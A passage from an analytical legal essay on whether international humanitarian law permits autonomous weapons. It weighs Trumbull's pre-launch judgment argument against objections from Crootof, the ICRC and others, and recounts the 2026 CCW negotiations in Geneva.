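This is persuasive for the command centre, since it would be strange if the law made an attacker kill ten cleaners and secretaries to avoid killing four by mistake. But the argument depends on the civilians being inside a building that is itself a lawful target. A school bus on an ordinary road is not inside such a target, and a commander can't change that by treating the whole search area as one. Additional Protocol I forbids bombarding a town as a single target when it contains several clearly separate military objectives. The command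 centre example is therefore not enough to support Wood's conclusion about construction vehicles.

It also depends on what counts as "incidental" harm, the only kind of civilian harm that the proportionality rule can permit. Wood can weigh the deaths of people whom a weapon strikes by mistake against the military advantage only if the word covers them as well as people harmed by a strike on something else. Scholars have paid surprisingly little attention to the word's meaning, according to the Lieber Institute's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of “Incidental” Civilian Harm* (2025).

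The launch decision is even harder when the weapon targets people. Trumbull's example is an attack on vehicles, but Wood extends Trumbull's argument to soldiers. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and the ICRC doubts that sensors could reliably distinguish someone laying down a rifle from someone about to raise it. Wood answers that the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that machines can recognise common signals such as raised hands. He adds that the law requires less of a pilot, who can't see whether a soldier below is badly wounded, than of an infantryman in the same trench.

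The comparison with the pilot supports Wood's argument less than it seems to. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may know even less than the pilot, but this is partly because they chose a weapon that strikes later and out of their sight. The duty to take precautions may have required them to use a weapon that let a person look first, if they could have. Wood does accept one firm limit, based on the IHL rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. He thinks an autonomous weapon used against people must either have some means of recognising the incapacitated or be used in a way that spares them, such as a single strike that cannot return to kill the wounded.

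## Judging whether the humans exercised enough judgment

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus even though its commander took every precaution in Trumbull's example. Investigators could not determine from the destruction alone whether the launch broke the law. Trumbull's answer depends on how IHL treats decisions people make without knowing the outcome.

### Judgment before launch

His argument, most of which appears in the Articles of War post, has four steps:

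1. IHL judges people's decisions rather than the results. The test is whether a combatant made a reasonable, good-faith assessment with the information they had, or should have had, at the time. Combatants are not strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault, for every civilian death.
2. That information may be incomplete or even wrong. Armies lawfully fire long-range weapons although circumstances at the target may change before they land.
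3. An autonomous weapon adds uncertainty, but this matters legally only if it prevents the commander from making an informed decision about distinction and proportionality.
4. Limits on time, area and type of target can reduce the uncertainty enough for the commander to make that decision before launch. The commander then doesn't need to control the weapon at the moment it strikes.

The first step is established law, and it gives commanders some latitude. According to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull accepts in his 2020 article that a single situation can have a range of lawful responses, so one officer might launch and another refuse on the same intelligence. But the words "should have had" mean that a commander who never opened the test report can't claim not to have known about the school bus problem. A commander who sends the drone over a town full of buses may also have broken the law,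 even if the drone happens to find a tank.

The dispute is over the fourth step, which does not follow from the first three. IHL could allow a good deal of uncertainty and still forbid people from approving, hours in advance, an attack on a target nobody has seen.

### How far the comparison with long-range weapons goes

A cruise missile flying at 550 miles an hour takes nearly two hours to reach a building 1,000 miles away. If a family walks in during that time, the launch was still lawful as long as the attacker had no reason to expect them. Trumbull is right that this kind of uncertainty is familiar from existing weapons.

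However, a person has usually chosen the building. Analysts may have watched it for days, estimated how many people sleep there and picked an hour when the street is quiet. Their uncertainty is limited to one place over two hours. Someone who launches a loitering munition has to consider every place in the search area for as long as the search lasts. The comparison therefore helps justify a delay between decision and explosion, but it does little to justify leaving the choice of target open during that delay.

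Mines are a closer match, since nobody chooses the particular vehicle that sets off an anti-vehicle mine. Trumbull reports that governments opposed to a rule on human control have used this example, arguing that people do not really "control" such a mine once they have laid it. The example supports Trumbull's case because it shows that IHL has not always required a person to pick out the individual target. But governments wrote special rules for mines rather than leaving them to the general rules on targeting, and advocates of a new treaty want roughly the same for autonomous weapons.

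An officer who orders a soldier to hold a road and fire at any enemy tank doesn't know which tank will come, and neither does an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon. But the soldier also has duties under IHL, and must hold fire if a crowd gathers around the tank. According to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull's view is that when a machine replaces the soldier, accountability shifts to the people who develop and deploy it. The officer must then make in advance the judgments the soldier would have made on the spot. That seems manageable on the open sea or along a deserted front. In a town, civilians rely heavily on the soldier's later judgment for protection, and limits on how long and where the weapon can operate are crude substitutes for it.

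### What a reasonable commander would have known

Trumbull concedes that reasonableness will be hard to assess at first. Lawyers judge a commander's decision partly by asking what other commanders would have done in the same conditions. They can compare an artillery officer with thousands of others who have fired on farmhouses, but they have very few people to compare with a commander who let a drone hunt for tanks over a valley for 24 hours. They also have no settled practice to show whether 12 hours would have been more reasonable.

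Six years after his article, this experience is still limited and disputed. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still remotely in control. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports campaigners' claims that armies have already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. More use would not necessarily solve the problem, because armies keep much of what they learn secret and a common practice can be careless.

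Trumbull's second concession is what he calls the "distributed knowledge problem". A commander depends on programmers, testers, intelligence units, friendly forces, satellite images, weather forecasters and the weapon's own sensors. Suppose a tester knows that the drone misclassifies one model of bus as an armoured vehicle, and an intelligence officer who has never heard of the test result knows that the town is using that model to evacuate its hospital. The commander has a summary from each of them, but the model appears in neither. Together they knew enough to stop the launch, yet it is hard to say which of them behaved unreasonably.

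Armies have always divided knowledge in this way, as when a pilot relies on a targeting cell. Autonomous weapons make the problem worse because some of the crucial knowledge is about how software behaves, and the people who have it may work for a contractor and may have left the project years earlier.

Information from the weapon's own sensors is especially hard to deal with. A drone's camera may record children boarding a bus a minute before the strike, but if the radio link is jammed, nobody sees the pictures. If the law counts only information that a person had or should have had, the recording can't make the launch unreasonable. An army could then reduce what its commanders are answerable for by buying weapons that send them less information. Trumbull's test can deal with this only if "should have had" covers the choice to use such a weapon, so that a commander who could have kept a working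 video link must explain why they didn't.

### Recklessness, rules of engagement and state responsibility

Trumbull denies that these difficulties create an accountability gap. Someone who deliberately directs an autonomous weapon at civilians commits a war crime. For cases without clear intent, he proposes recklessness as the threshold, according to The Regulatory Review. In law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

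A commander would probably meet that test if they had read that the drone attacks one school bus in ten and still launched it over a town during the school run to destroy a single vehicle. The officer who didn't read the report is a harder case. If their ignorance was unreasonable, the launch was unlawful, but they did not consciously take a risk they never noticed. The law is also unsettled on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in a case about attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

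Trumbull wants states to develop norms of professional behaviour and national rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when and how they may use force, to show where reasonable conduct ends. An army might forbid its units to launch over a town without surveillance from the past hour, or require the launching officer to acknowledge the weapon's known errors in writing, so that the officer could not later claim to have been unaware of them. Such rules would partly make up for the missing practice, and armies could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

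Rules of engagement would be a weak benchmark on their own because each government writes its own and keeps many of them secret. A state that permitted 48-hour searches over cities could say that its commanders had behaved as their profession expected. The rules can also be stricter than IHL for political reasons, so breaking one doesn't prove that an attack was unlawful. They would be more useful if states published the parts on autonomous weapons so that outsiders could compare them.

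Trumbull also suggests giving more weight to state responsibility. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces. This helps with the distributed knowledge problem. A court would not need to find one person who knew about both the test result and the evacuation, since the tester and the intelligence officer worked for the same state. But usually no court has the power to hear an injured party's case and hold a state at war responsible for a single strike.

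### Crootof's objection

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that autonomous weapons will cause serious violations of IHL without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. A weapon might sink a cruise ship even though its engineers, its testers and the commander who launched it had all acted responsibly, and no one would be criminally liable. Crootof proposes a new category, the "war tort", for which the state would be responsible, much as a company can be for harm from a dangerous product.

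Trumbull could reply that if IHL judges decisions, and every decision was reasonable, the sinking was a terrible accident but not a violation. That seems to be the better reading of the present targeting rules, but it limits what his appeal to state responsibility can achieve. A state is responsible when it breaches an obligation. If the obligation was to decide reasonably, the passengers' families have no claim against a state whose people all did so.

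Conventional weapons also go astray without anyone being at fault, and the law has tolerated this. The case for treating autonomous weapons differently is that their errors may be more frequent and harder to trace, and that a fault in shared software can cause the same error across a whole fleet. A duty to compensate would also give the state a reason to test the weapons beyond the bare minimum. A government could accept Trumbull's account of when a commander breaks the law and still pay the families.

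### Objections to judging in advance

The ICRC agrees with Trumbull about who is responsible. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that the commander remains accountable and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law". Both also hold that IHL requires judgments about a specific context, but they disagree about how specific it must be. For Trumbull, "tanks in this valley tonight" can be enough if the commander knows the valley. The ICRC is much less willing to accept an assessment of a type of target in place of an assessment of the actual attack, particularly where civilians are present.

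Trumbull has the stronger case when the tanks are in an empty valley, because looking at each one separately would add almost nothing to what the commander already knows. The ICRC's objection is hard to answer where civilians come and go, because whether a strike is proportionate may depend on facts that don't yet exist when the commander assesses it.

In 2025, Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict approached the issue through "cognitive agency", which emphasizes people doing the thinking that IHL requires. A planning program might propose a search area, a time limit and a confidence level, and a tired officer might accept all three in a few seconds. The settings could be sensible, and an investigator who looked only at them would find nothing wrong, yet it is doubtful that the officer assessed anything. Since Trumbull holds that people cannot delegate their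 legal duties to machines, he should presumably object to this as well. He would then need to explain how much an officer must understand for accepting a setting to count as a judgment, which his account leaves vague.

International law scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky raised a different objection in 2025, that even lawful use of autonomous weapons may defeat the law's humanitarian purpose. For example, the proportionality rule applies to each attack and doesn't limit the total harm from all attacks. If cheap drones let an army make a hundred times as many strikes, each with a small and lawful expected toll, far more civilians could die without any violation of the law.

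Recent wars show how much harm drones can do, but not yet what autonomy adds. NPR reported that the UN attributed 80 percent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones. People still controlled those drones, so the figure also shows that a human decision at the moment of attack is not enough to protect civilians. Trumbull could accept the argument about numbers, because he claims that commanders can comply with IHL, not that compliance keeps the death toll low. But the death toll matters a great deal to governments deciding whether existing law is good enough.

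### Bans and meaningful human control

In the Lawfare essay, Trumbull weighs two kinds of new rule that would go beyond testing and review. One is a ban on some category of autonomous weapon. He thinks a ban is unlikely to work, partly because autonomy is a capability rather than a type of weapon and partly because states had no accepted definition. Governments have since agreed on a definition, AFP reported, which weakens the second reason.

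In 2024 the UN secretary-general proposed banning weapons that no human controls or oversees and that cannot be used lawfully under IHL. Trumbull takes the second condition to mean weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause superfluous injury. Existing law already forbids those, so on his reading the ban would mostly repeat it, though a treaty could add ways of enforcing it.

His objections have less force against a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants. Negotiators could define that ban by its target, without deciding how much autonomy is too much. The argument for it is also partly ethical. Hinds called leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm a "moral red line" that better technology cannot fix. This objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, so evidence that a machine could comply with IHL doesn't rebut it.

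Trumbull also doubts that a ban would restrain the armies most likely to develop autonomous weapons. He argues that governments could give up anti-personnel mines without losing much because the mines had limited military value, whereas autonomous weapons can process data and act far faster than people. He expects a sweeping treaty to resemble the nuclear weapons ban, which attracted states that were unlikely to build such weapons. It might help create a norm over time, but it could also end the discussions in the GGE and make armies outside it more secretive.

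The other kind of rule is a duty to keep "meaningful human control", which most of the GGE supported when Trumbull wrote. The United States and a minority of other states objected that the phrase was too vague and wrongly suggested physical control, and that human control is only one way of complying with IHL. Trumbull is more open to the idea than his former government was. He calls some form of positive duty "intuitively appealing", because a weapon that nobody can direct at a military objective endangers civilians and has no military use.

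He also points out that the two sides already agree on a lot. In 2021 the United States joined a statement at the UN that "the human element is and must remain central in the use of force". It later proposed, with nine other countries, that states develop only weapons whose effects they can anticipate and control as distinction and proportionality require. As for vagueness, IHL already contains phrases such as "all feasible precautions", which leave armies some discretion and become clearer through practice.

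That defence of vagueness is reasonable, but it is in tension with his concession that little practice exists. The first armies to use these weapons widely would do most to settle what "meaningful" means, and they have an interest in a lenient standard. The GGE has found it very hard to say how much human involvement is necessary, and what kind, which suggests that its members disagree on substance even though they use the same language.

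Trumbull writes that a duty of control or judgment would "arguably" go further than existing IHL. This is slightly surprising, because he also holds that IHL already requires human judgment. He may have included "arguably" as a concession to lawyers like Jensen who deny this. A treaty duty of human judgment would then settle that dispute in Trumbull's favour, and armies that already follow his reading would have to change little. They could have to change much more under a duty of human control, if it meant that someone had to be able to intervene during the attack.

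### What governments decided in 2026

In October 2024 Trumbull wrote that negotiations on a binding instrument seemed inevitable in some forum and would probably begin within a few years. He was encouraged by the GGE's 2023 mandate, which he called a "negotiation mandate". The mandate's wording was more cautious, since the experts were to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

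The number of countries that considered the GGE's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research, which belongs to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In September 2026, the GGE adopted its text by consensus. The text is not binding, but The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in over a decade.

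The CCW's Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. Ziegler (2026) relayed in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries had spoken for negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. But the CCW decides by consensus. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc, citing Politico, wrote that two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted firm rules, softened their positions in the last hours for fear of getting nothing.

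The delegates announced at 4:30 on the Saturday morning that they would "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The GGE is to report back in 2028, and the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons IHL can forbid and which it can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

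So far this bears out only part of Trumbull's prediction. Governments have agreed to draft something, and he correctly expected the United States to insist that it be non-binding. They have not agreed to negotiate a treaty, and the secretary-general's target of concluding one by 2026 can no longer be met. But Trumbull's "few years" are not over, and he did not say that the talks had to take place in the CCW. The UN General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. If the countries that want binding rules lose patience and turn to the General Assembly, Trumbull will have been right about the talks, but they may produce what he advised against, a sweeping treaty that the main military powers do not join.
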